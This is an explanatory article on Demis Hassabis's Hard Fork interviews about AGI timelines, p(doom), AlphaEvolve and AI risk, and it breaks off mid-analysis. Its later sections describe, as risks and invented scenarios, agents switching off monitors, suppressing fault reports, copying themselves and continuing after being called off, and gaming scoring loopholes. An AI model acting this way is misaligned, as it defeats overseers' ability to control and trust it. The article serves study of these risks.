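# Demis Hassabis on the Hard Fork podcast: AGI around 2030 and the two main dangers of AI

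## The podcast, its guest and the February 2024 interview

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, in February 2024 and again in May 2025. On the podcast he forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) for about 2030. Commentators often cite this forecast along with two main dangers of AI that he named in other interviews: misuse by bad actors, and technical risk from increasingly autonomous systems.

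Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, and Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer, hosted Hard Fork from the fall of 2022 until September 2026. Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that they had pitched it in 2021 as a show mostly about cryptocurrency. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the show began, and AI became its main subject. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were soon regular guests, and by Newton's account the hosts asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. But the show was for a general audience, and the hosts asked Hassabis broad questions.

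Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group. DeepMind first became known for its work on games, where a program can learn by trial and error because the score measures how well it is doing. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The laboratory has also applied machine learning to nuclear fusion, but Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* describes AGI as the much grander ambition behind such projects. Hassabis was chief executive at the time of both podcast interviews. He gave up that title in August 2026 to become chairman of Google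 DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

### Four terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and predictions of when it will arrive depend on the definition used. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* defines it more loosely as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The difference between "all" and "a broad range" could change the predicted date by years. A system that writes excellent software but cannot remember last month's conversation might meet the looser definition but would fail the stricter one.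 Hassabis explained his own demanding standard in May 2025.

In this field, a timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again.

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. People define "doom" differently, so two people can give the same percentage for different events. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

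### A twenty-year project

Roose and Newton recorded the first interview on Wednesday 21 February 2024, and the Times released it two days later. A run of model releases prompted the interview, which had no connection with Google's annual developer conference, I/O, then still three months away. The New York Times' *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on the Path From Chatbots...* (2024), the description of the 56-minute episode, lists its topics as the new models Gemini and Gemma, the existential risks of AI, Hassabis's timelines and the world after AGI. Between the recording and the release, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after criticism of pictures showing people of color in Nazi-era uniforms.

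Three published accounts cover what Hassabis said: that description, a summary by Shortform under the same title, and notes by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. All three paraphrase him, so the wording below for the podcast comes from these accounts, not from the transcript.

In discussing when AGI might arrive, Hassabis referred to DeepMind's 2010 business plan, in which the company predicted that reaching AGI would take about twenty years. He thought the work was on track. According to Shortform, he would not be surprised to see systems with AGI capabilities within the next decade or sooner. He added that current techniques might stop making progress without major innovation, which Shortform's summary compares to Nobel Prize-level work.

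Hassabis gave almost the same answer in a second interview that week, which has a full public transcript. In *Demis Hassabis*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel mentioned that Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, and asked Hassabis for his own estimate. Hassabis declined to name a year because there were too many unknowns and human ingenuity keeps producing surprises. He then brought up the twenty-year project, joked that such projects usually stay twenty years away, and concluded, "I wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade."

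Hassabis makes two claims in that answer, and they differ in strength. Being "on track" in a twenty-year project that began in 2010 points to AGI in about 2030. He also says he would not be surprised by AGI "within the next decade," which from February 2024 runs to early 2034, but a person can be unsurprised by an event that they think has a one-in-three chance. Neither remark is a forecast that AGI will come in 2030. Retellings and headlines tend to make such remarks sound more certain. Shortform's overview does this slightly, turning his lack of surprise into an expectation that AGI will potentially arrive within the decade.

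The origin of the twenty-year figure is less clear. Hassabis told Patel that Legg had always thought in terms of compute curves, the growth over time in the computing power available to train AI, and had loosely compared them with the number of neurons and synapses in the brain. Hassabis said that by early 2024 the large models were at roughly the right order of magnitude. If the plan was based on that comparison, being on track meant mainly that the hardware had arrived on schedule, which would not imply that the remaining ideas would too.

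The scaling hypothesis is the idea that enough computing power, applied to enough varied data, will produce intelligence without any further conceptual advance. Hassabis called this an empirical question. He said that nearly everyone, including the people who first worked on scaling, had been surprised by how far it had gone, and that nobody knew whether it would level off. He said about half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into inventing the next architectures and algorithms. His "loose" bet was that AGI would need both.

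He said large models would be part of the final system, as predictors of how the world behaves, but would need a planning mechanism on top. His example was AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its planning mechanism searches through possible sequences of steps and uses the model to judge which are worth pursuing. With a better model, it has to search less. By his figures, a traditional chess program may examine millions of positions for each move, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a human grandmaster a few hundred. Most real tasks, unlike games, have no score, so somebody has to specify the goal. He also listed memory of past conversations and factual reliability among the missing abilities, several of which a chatbot needs to become an agent.

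A technical remark Hassabis made to Patel partly explains why he was reluctant to name a year for AGI. Developers can often predict a larger model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the data it learns from, before they build the model. But the abilities that people care about, such as skill at mathematics, do not always improve in line with the loss, so predicting the loss is not yet enough to predict when AGI will arrive. Extrapolations across several orders of magnitude also sometimes fail, so he thought a laboratory should scale up by at most about a factor of ten between generations.

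### A risk without a number

The hosts also asked for his p(doom). According to Mowshowitz's notes, Hassabis was dismayed by the state of the debate and refused to give a figure. He pointed to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks but disagree sharply about the danger. If experts of that rank cannot agree, he reasoned, then nobody knows, and a precise probability is nonsense. He did claim to know that the risk is not zero, and he argued that it deserves careful research now, even if it turns out to be relatively small, because starting just before AGI arrives would be too late. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

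Mowshowitz did not think this was a sound way to reason privately about probabilities, though he allowed that it might be smart public relations, given how people react to any particular number. He was more disappointed by the appeal to Hinton and LeCun. He thought Hassabis was well able to judge which of the two had the better arguments, but had weighed their eminence instead. He also doubted that Hassabis's answer was entirely candid.

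The published estimates give Hassabis some support. Axios collected several in September 2026. Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. LeCun says only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who produces such numbers is "really just making a wild guess." These estimates reflect how worried each person is and have no track record. Averaging them would be hard to justify because the speakers do not all mean the same thing by doom.

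But that is an argument against precision, so Mowshowitz's complaint still holds. Disagreement between experts justifies a wide range, but it doesn't justify omitting a range altogether. "Not zero" excludes almost nothing, since it covers both one in a billion and 99%.

Whether the vagueness of Hassabis's answer matters depends on the decision. On a simple expected-value view, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that risk the precaution removes, is greater than what the precaution sacrifices as a fraction of what the catastrophe would destroy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety research program uses resources worth 0.001% of what is at stake and removes 10% of the risk. The program is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%. Nearly anyone who takes the subject seriously would accept that it is, so Hassabis's answer is good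 enough for this decision. Now suppose that a long delay in building AGI would halve the risk but lose 1% of what is at stake, because cures and discoveries would come late or never. The threshold is then 2%. Hinton's estimate is well above that, but someone who shares LeCun's view may well put the risk below it. This decision therefore requires settling, or at least weighing, the expert disagreement that Hassabis cited as his reason for not being more specific.

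So his advice to prepare implies a lower bound on the risk, which he could have stated. It gives no guidance on when to slow down or stop, and he was no more definite about that with Patel. Patel asked what would have to be true of a model for him to keep developing it when it might be able to speed up its own improvement. He answered that researchers would need to understand the systems far better before he could even list the conditions. He did describe how he would prepare: tests of whether a system can deceive its makers or copy itself out of their control, sealed environments for experiments, narrow AI tools to help people analyze more general systems, and better ways of reading a model's internal representations. If a model did something it had been told not to do and then lied about it, he would ideally pause to find out why.

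The five years are awkward for Hassabis too. They run to early 2029, so if the twenty-year plan was on schedule, the better answer would come only about a year before AGI, close to the eve he had warned against. Still, Mowshowitz seems right to have taken the remark as evidence that Hassabis did not expect AGI very soon.

He took a similar approach on 4 December 2025, when he spoke to Mike Allen of Axios on a stage in San Francisco. *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away. He also spoke of catastrophic outcomes, naming attacks on energy and water systems as the most obvious case, but the report contains no probability for them. He was willing by then to give a range for the date of AGI, which is also deeply uncertain, and he could just as honestly have given a wide range for the probability of catastrophe.

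### Who would hold the power

According to Shortform's summary, the February 2024 episode also touched on the worry that AI could centralize power and wealth, with risks for everyone if the benefits are not evenly spread. Hassabis called for a methodical rather than reckless approach, with strong safety measures, an ethical framework and international cooperation on governance. He acknowledged that geopolitical tension made cooperation hard, but was somewhat encouraged by the AI safety summit Britain had hosted the previous autumn, which national leaders attended.

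A company could share the benefits of its AI, such as medical discoveries, with the whole world and still decide alone what to build next. Patel asked whether a private company would still be in charge of superhuman AI. Hassabis replied that the technology was much bigger than any one company or even the industry, and that civil society, universities and governments all had to help decide its uses, ideally through a discussion at the level of the United Nations. He did not say who would decide if they failed to agree, or which decisions Google would hand over.

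One way to disperse control is to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter it. Google had just done this with Gemma, a family of small models that can run on a laptop. Hassabis was reluctant to do the same with the most capable general systems. He asked how anyone would stop bad actors, from individuals to rogue states, from using them for harm, and he had heard no convincing answer from advocates of openness. His objection is serious, but withholding the weights leaves the strongest models with the few companies that can afford to train them. Hassabis expected Google to have "by far" the most computing power of any research laboratory that year.

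## May 2025: AGI "just after" 2030

Hassabis returned to Hard Fork fifteen months later, when Roose and Newton interviewed him on 21 May 2025 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, during the week of I/O. The 74-minute episode, The New York Times' *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), came out that Friday. The hosts had noticed that senior Google executives now talked openly about AGI, which Google researchers had once treated as an eccentric interest of DeepMind's in London. Hassabis said human-level AI was quite close, maybe closer than people had thought even a couple of years before.

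The transcript quoted here is AI-generated and comes from the podcast app Metacast. It contains mistakes (such as "Asabas" for Hassabis) and does not identify the speakers, so it is often unclear which host asked a question. The forecast is probably transcribed correctly, because Hassabis gave the same range of years in another interview the day before.

### The exchange with Sergey Brin

That other interview was on stage at I/O with Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, joined them as a surprise guest. Near the end, Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. According to the transcript on the website Singju Post, Brin said the question drew a fine line, then chose before 2030, while Hassabis chose "just after." Brin joked that he could simply ask for AGI while Hassabis had to deliver it, and one of them added, "Stop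 sandbagging."

Sandbagging means deliberately understating what you expect to achieve so that the result looks better. The Hard Fork hosts and VentureBeat attribute the remark to Brin. Singju Post prints it under Hassabis's name, probably by mistake, since only Hassabis had given a late date.

The joke reflects a real conflict of interest. Hassabis ran the laboratory that was supposed to build AGI, and a manager who is responsible for meeting a deadline has a reason to set it late. Brin told Kantrowitz that he spent his own time on Gemini's technical details while people like Hassabis handled management. But heads of AI companies also have a reason to name early dates, because these attract staff and investors. Nothing in either interview shows that Hassabis privately expected AGI sooner.

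The next day, the hosts asked Hassabis a more serious version of the question: what did he or Brin see that the other did not, given that they presumably had the same information and roadmaps? Hassabis answered that there was not much difference between just before 2030 and just after. His reading is more plausible than VentureBeat's, which took the exchange as a sign of fundamentally different approaches. The two predictions may be only months apart. The two men may also have meant different things by AGI, because Brin had described it earlier in the talk as something of a spectrum, while Hassabis defines it strictly.

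### Most of the probability between 2030 and 2035

Hassabis told the hosts that he thinks of the date as a probability distribution, with most of the probability between five and ten years away, which from May 2025 means May 2030 to May 2035. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) and many later retellings give the date as "around 2030," which is the early end of his range.

"Just after 2030" and "mostly between 2030 and 2035" differ slightly as forecasts. If "mostly" means, say, a 70% chance spread evenly over the five years from May 2030, with the other 30% split equally between earlier and later dates, then AGI is as likely as not to arrive by November 2032. Even if all of that 30% fell before May 2030, the date would be in the autumn of 2031. The two statements are consistent if the probability is concentrated at the start of the range, or if "just after 2030" was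 his single most likely date, with a long tail of later ones. Hassabis did not say which he meant, and Kantrowitz had only asked him whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Someone planning around the forecast should probably take it to mean that AGI could well exist by 2031, not that it probably will.

He gave three reasons for his uncertainty: anything five to ten years off is hard to predict precisely, nobody knows how many more breakthroughs AGI requires, and people define AGI differently. The number of breakthroughs probably matters most. On stage he had guessed one or two, but even if that is right, nobody can predict when they will happen. The disagreement over definitions should not widen his own range much, because he says he has always used the same one.

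He also said that his timeline had been "pretty consistent" since 2010, when DeepMind began its twenty-year plan. An interview from four months earlier makes this hard to accept as stated. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, published on 23 January, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him whether AGI was a couple of years away, and he replied that it was probably three to five, which means January 2028 to January 2030. The range he gave in May begins about four months after that one ends. His January estimate would have put him on Brin's side.

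In four months, the start of his range moved more than two years later and the end more than five years later. A change of definition does not explain the move, because in January too he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. The year 2030 is the end of the first range and the start of the second. He may have been speaking loosely both times, in which case neither the start nor the end of the range deserves much weight. A year later he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

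Hassabis did not seem to think a few years either way mattered much. The hosts mentioned a memo in which Brin had told Google employees they were in the home stretch, and asked Hassabis whether he agreed. He said they were past the middle game, a chess term, and that two, five and ten years were all short given the size of the change he expected.

### Everything the human brain can do

Hassabis's forecast is bolder than its date suggests because he sets such a high bar for AGI. On Hard Fork, he said AGI should be able to do everything the human brain can do, "even theoretically." He said a system that could do what a typical person can do would be a big milestone and very important economically, but he would not call it AGI. He gave a fuller definition on stage in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025), where he said the standard is the brain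 as an architecture. He said AGI would have to show the range of what the best humans in history did with that architecture, and named Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie.

Axios, reporting the same talk, defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities. Combining that definition with Hassabis's date makes his forecast seem slower than it was. If a system that can do what Einstein and Mozart did arrives just after 2030, a system that can do most of what ordinary people do should arrive earlier, and it would bring many of the effects on jobs that people associate with AGI.

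He named two gaps between the systems of 2025 and this standard. One is invention. Solving a mathematical conjecture is "pretty good," he said, but coming up with one as significant as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur, is much harder. In January his test had instead been whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or invented Go rather than just playing it well.

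AI has since done the part of his example that he considered easier. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several checkers. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes human researchers as still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies.

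Some consider the demand for invention unfair, but Hassabis cannot be accused of moving the goalposts, because he made that demand eighteen months before the proof. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, accuses a fellow researcher of this for dismissing AI's creativity, within a week of the proof, because no AI had posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

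His test is hard to apply in practice, though, because mathematicians recognize a great conjecture partly by what they later build on it, which can take decades. If an AI system posed one in 2026, nobody might know for a long time. Posing the Riemann hypothesis was also not obviously harder than proving it, since nobody has managed to prove it in the 167 years since it was posed.

The other gap is consistency. Hassabis thinks a general system should be consistent enough that even top experts would find it very difficult to catch it in a flaw, especially a trivial one. He said on stage that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious hole in an AGI, whereas in May 2025 one person could find one in existing systems within minutes, such as a high school math problem they got wrong or a simple game they could not play. This test is much easier to run than the one for invention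 because it requires only a team of experts and a couple of months. A system could also close one gap without the other, for example by proving famous theorems while still making silly mistakes.

### Scaling and new ideas together

The hosts asked whether the gaps would close gradually, with each model improving on the last by a few percent, or through a breakthrough that set off an intelligence explosion. Hassabis said it could be both, much as he had told Patel in 2024. For incremental progress, he listed pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data; post-training, which refines its behavior; and inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. He also cited research into new methods that might produce another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

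He wants both because they help each other. A better base model lets researchers try more things with it, and a new method can multiply the value of a large model. He told Kantrowitz that the next innovation might bring a tenfold leap just as the scaling reached it. Brin agreed that AGI would take both, but guessed that better algorithms would matter more than computing power, as they had in simulating how stars and planets move under gravity.

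DeepMind's game programs give some evidence for this. With search turned off, AlphaGo or AlphaZero played the first move its model produced and was at roughly master level. With search turned on, the same model was far stronger than the world champion. Hassabis said search added more than 600 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 600 points higher than an opponent should score about 97% of the available game points.

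In a game, however, the program has a perfect model of the rules, while a system planning in the real world has to rely on an imperfect model. Hassabis pointed out that the model's errors can compound over a long plan. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 100-step plan has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. This is one reason he wanted much more accurate models of the world. He said Deep Think, a new Gemini feature that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against each other, was "maybe part of one" of the missing breakthroughs.

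The hosts also raised journalist Karen Hao's argument that small, specialized models could avoid the enormous cost of general ones. Hassabis replied that DeepMind's efficient small models depend on large ones, because DeepMind makes them by distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one. He also supported specialized systems like AlphaFold, since they can help science now, before AGI.

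### How AlphaEvolve works

His main example of a new method built on top of a language model was AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind had announced a week earlier. It writes computer programs and improves them by a process that resembles natural selection. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without making a triangle or a closed loop of four links. AlphaEvolve would approach it as follows.

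1. A person supplies a simple program that draws such a network, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that scores the result. The score could be the number of links, minus a penalty for each triangle or four-link loop.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs so far and writes many slightly different versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores its network.
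4. The programs with the highest scores become the starting material for the next round, and the cycle repeats.

Hassabis described the division of labor a little differently from Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). He said the fast model, Gemini Flash, generates possibilities and the stronger one, Gemini Pro, criticizes them and decides which are promising. In the announcement, both models propose programs and automated evaluators score them. The announcement is probably the accurate version, and the difference matters because a fixed piece of code that counts links is much less likely than another language model to give a bad program a high score.

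The evaluator also makes wild guesses useful. One of the hosts noticed that the system seemed to benefit from hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Hassabis agreed that in this setting one might call it imagination. Most of the crazy ideas fail, but one or two may lead to a valuable part of the search space, and the evaluator identifies them. Georgiev and colleagues observed something similar when they mixed a cheap model with an expensive one. The cheap model's ideas were generally worse, but the mixture sometimes did better than the expensive model alone, possibly because the cheap model added variety.

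By May 2025, AlphaEvolve had produced useful but modest results. DeepMind applied it to more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution for about 75% and improved on it for 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

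That last figure bears on the timeline because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and was helping to train it. If AI systems could improve themselves in a strong loop, AGI might come well before 2030. Hassabis accepted this possibility on stage but told Hard Fork that AlphaEvolve was a very early form of self-improvement, with people still involved, that saved a few percentage points on existing tasks. A 1% saving shortens a three-month training run by about a day.

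Hassabis also said that AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and that DeepMind still had to generalize it. Georgiev and colleagues tested the system on 67 problems and found that, even where answers could be checked, it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. It also did much better with advice from an expert. In one case it missed the best known construction until they told it how good a solution was possible, after which it found several. They concluded that it excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

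Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses of the system in DNA sequencing, power grids and chip design, and Google has offered it to all its cloud customers since July 2026. The listed tasks all have a score, such as the number of sequencing errors or the share of workable plans for a power grid. To close Hassabis's invention gap in the same way, somebody would have to write an evaluator that scores how significant a new conjecture is, and it is hard to see what that code would measure.

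## The two dangers: where Hassabis names them and what they leave out

AlphaEvolve also prompted the first safety question of the May 2025 interview. One of the hosts had spoken to someone in AI safety who worried less about the system than about how Google DeepMind had introduced it. Google had used AlphaEvolve for months to run its data centers and train its models more efficiently before announcing it. The host asked whether, if AI systems were starting to improve themselves, Google would also keep AGI, or even superintelligence, to itself for a while.

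Hassabis replied that there was a trade-off between careful internal testing and getting criticism from academics and outside testers, who sometimes include government safety institutes. The host pointed out that Google had been using AlphaEvolve, not just testing it, and that the critic wanted good habits in place before such systems came close to AGI. Hassabis said he did not know the details of those months, that the tool had been much narrower at first, and that it carried no AGI-type risk. He thought the matter would become more serious once DeepMind could use the tool in its "main branch," and said it was still separate from Gemini.

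The separation was not complete, since AlphaEvolve had already shortened Gemini's training. He also mostly discussed release, although the question was about disclosure. A company can announce a system and its capabilities without letting anyone use it, so the need for testing is no reason to stay silent. There is a similar gap in the plan for regulation that Hassabis later set out in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that laboratories share their most advanced models with a US standards body up to 30 days before release. Because that deadline depends on release, a laboratory that used a model only internally would never reach it.

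### "Very serious" in two or three years

The hosts had noticed that people in AI seemed to talk less about safety as the systems got stronger, including at the I/O keynote the day before. Hassabis said DeepMind was as committed to safety as ever, and that its founders had planned from the beginning for success and the risks it would bring. Five or ten years earlier, he might have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory, but he now thought releasing it to the public had been useful overall, because tens of millions of users find flaws that a test team of 100 or 1,000 people misses.

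This is a good argument for flaws that are rare and minor. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A team of 1,000 testers who hold 100 conversations each has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while ten million users with one conversation each will see it about ten times. But if the fault is that the model gives people usable instructions for a weapon, those ten sightings are the harm that testing was meant to prevent. Hassabis partly recognized this. He said it was good that the industry had been learning while its systems were not yet very powerful, and that developers want to know as much as possible ahead of time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main paper on the subject, had taken a firmer position the month before, stating that developers cannot wait until severe harms happen to decide how to prevent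 them.

Hassabis expected things to get "very serious" in two or three years, when agents become really capable. That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, about two years or more before his range for AGI begins, so his warning does not depend on AGI arriving when he expects. He said the field needed a step change in research on understanding and controlling such systems. He also wanted international norms for the use of AI, and benchmarks for safety and reliability, which he said did not yet exist.

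The hosts asked Hassabis about export controls. He doubted that many places should be able to train the most advanced models, but he also wanted the rest of the world to adopt Western technology. He did not say how he would balance the two. He hoped that the longer timelines would prove right, because they would leave time for international cooperation, at least among scientists, before the last steps to AGI.

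### Where he names the pair

Hassabis does not list the two dangers in Metacast's transcript of the May 2025 episode. The closest he comes is to mention "controllability" and, shortly afterwards, the "uncontrolled proliferation" of the technology, but he does not present them as a pair. His exact words in the February 2024 episode have not been checked.

Hassabis did name two dangers on Google DeepMind's own podcast in 2024: bad uses by individuals or nations, and the AI itself going off the rails as it gets closer to AGI. He said "different solutions for those two problems" were needed but did not elaborate.

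A fuller version appeared in Time on 27 April 2025, less than a month before the second Hard Fork interview. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis for the worst-case scenario, and he named "two main buckets of risk." One was that bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, would use AI to cause harm. The other was "AGI risk itself," which he described as the difficulty of staying in charge of systems as they become more autonomous. Citing Hard Fork for this list therefore represents his opinion correctly but gives the wrong source.

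Perrigo objected that this was not a worst case and asked again. Hassabis then described only misuse, with people using systems that should find cures to find toxins instead. He gave no similar example of what an uncontrolled system might do. When Perrigo asked whether AI would seek power and deceive people by default or only in rare cases, he again said that the risk was unknown. He saw some evidence that control might be easier than the most pessimistic people expected, but thought the remaining risk was significant.

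### Access for good users but not bad ones

Misuse is hard to prevent because the same ability often serves both good and bad ends. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but a poisoner can use the same predictions to choose the deadliest. The developer cannot remove the harmful use without losing the useful one. It can instead control who uses the model and for what, and Hassabis called this "a really hard conundrum."

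Nearly everyone who asks about a dangerous subject has a good reason, which makes filtering difficult. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a model detailed questions about viruses means harm. A filter that stops 99% of the people who mean harm, and wrongly stops only 1% of everyone else, will turn away about 1,000 honest users for each dangerous one it stops. Checking users' identities and professions in advance would reduce mistakes but also exclude people without the right credentials.

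Shah and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict its dangerous abilities to vetted users and protect its weights from theft. They can also use AI to strengthen the defenses of likely targets, for example by quickly repairing software flaws in power and water systems. Deleting a dangerous ability from the model would be ideal, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it, and it might damage useful abilities.

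Refusals, monitoring and vetting work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once anyone can download the weights, a user can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot see or prevent this. Theft has the same result, which is why Google DeepMind (2025) emphasized security so heavily in its summary of the paper. On the company's podcast, Hassabis called open release a one-way door because a company cannot recall an open model, though it can cut off someone who misuses a closed one. He suggested that laboratories might openly release only models about a year behind the best.

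Such a delay gives defenders a year to prepare, but the dangerous abilities still arrive. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (July 2026), Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have the hacking abilities of that summer's best systems, and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. He also said the big laboratories' future models would bring risks, so keeping weights closed would not be enough.

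Someone also has to decide who the good users are. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis obtained a promise that it would not use the lab's technology for military purposes. Perrigo reports that Google has since abandoned the promise and sells its AI to militaries including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis defended the change by arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He may be right, but many people would disagree with him about which armies are good actors, and technical safeguards cannot settle that disagreement.

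Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so a developer cannot misuse its own model, even if it intends harm. Hassabis's wording is broader, since a company could also be a bad actor, but his remedy of restricting access assumes that whoever controls access is trustworthy. The same worry about centralized power came up in the February 2024 episode.

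### Control of systems that act alone

Technical risk can arise without a malicious user. A chatbot usually gives its answer to a person, who can notice a mistake before acting on it, but an agent acts on its own, and the person may see only the result. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking a single day's actions takes about 167 hours. Developers therefore have to rely on other AI systems for much of the checking, and they need some reason to trust those systems too.

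More capable systems are also harder to judge. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the model "knows" they are wrong. They use "knows" loosely, to include habits the model picked up in training. Hassabis said on the 2024 podcast that deception was the most important dangerous ability to test for, because a model that can deceive its testers makes every other test unreliable.

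He told Perrigo that highly capable, self-improving systems must also be unable to move the safeguards. Whether they can depends on their access as well as their intelligence. An agent that maintains a company's software may have permission to edit the program that monitors it. If the monitor slows down the task and the developers have rewarded the agent only for finishing, switching the monitor off may be the quickest way to finish, even if the agent has no aversion to being monitored. By October 2026, Hassabis was calling that year's hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

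Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defense. The first is to train the model well, which requires people, helped by AI, to recognize good and bad behavior even in tasks they could not do themselves. The second, in case the training fails, is to limit the model's permissions and monitor it constantly, as a company would with an employee it does not trust. Shah and colleagues warn against carelessly combining the two. If developers penalize a model in training whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to hide the behavior instead of stopping it.

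### Four ways to cause a blackout

An electricity grid can show how well the two dangers cover the possibilities. All four of these cases are invented.

- An extortion gang tells an AI agent to break into a grid operator's computers and shut down a substation. The agent does exactly that. This is misuse.
- The operator's own agent, which its makers rewarded for keeping reported faults low, learns to suppress the fault reports. Nobody repairs the equipment, and it fails. This is technical risk.
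- The gang tells its agent to shut down one substation and then stop. To avoid interruption, the agent copies itself to other machines, and it continues after the gang calls it off. This is both.
- Ten power companies use agents to cut their costs. Each agent finds that its company can save money by keeping less spare capacity and buying from the others in an emergency. Any company that keeps more has to charge more and loses customers. On a very cold evening they all need to buy, and none has power to sell. This is neither.

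In the last case nobody meant any harm. Every agent did what its owner wanted, and the owner could understand what it was doing and stop it. A rule that made all ten companies keep a reserve would have prevented the blackout, but replacing one agent with a safer one, or one manager with a more careful one, would not have been enough.

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow, as when an agent overloads a power line because nobody has told it that the line needs maintenance. Hassabis's technical risk is broad enough to include both. Structural risks come from the way that many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and neither of his two dangers covers them. The paper does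 not present its four areas as a complete or tidy classification. One of its examples, a misaligned system that gets a criminal to help it steal its own weights, involves both misalignment and misuse.

The objection is older than the paper. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that analysts had described intentional misuse and accidental failures well, but that some dangers fit neither category, such as AI's potential to destabilize nuclear deterrence. They proposed looking not only at the people and machines involved but also at the situation a technology creates, such as whether it makes safety compete with performance or makes an industry look winner-take-all. Allan Dafoe has since joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote its 2025 paper.

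A race between two AI laboratories shows what this adds. Suppose being first to market is worth 100 to a laboratory, and each can either test its model for six months or skip the tests. If only one skips the tests, it is certain to be first; otherwise, each has an even chance. Each laboratory that skips the tests creates a 10% chance of an accident in which both laboratories lose 200. The expected results are as follows.

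| | The other laboratory tests | The other laboratory skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 50 | −20 |
| **Skip** | 80 | 10 |

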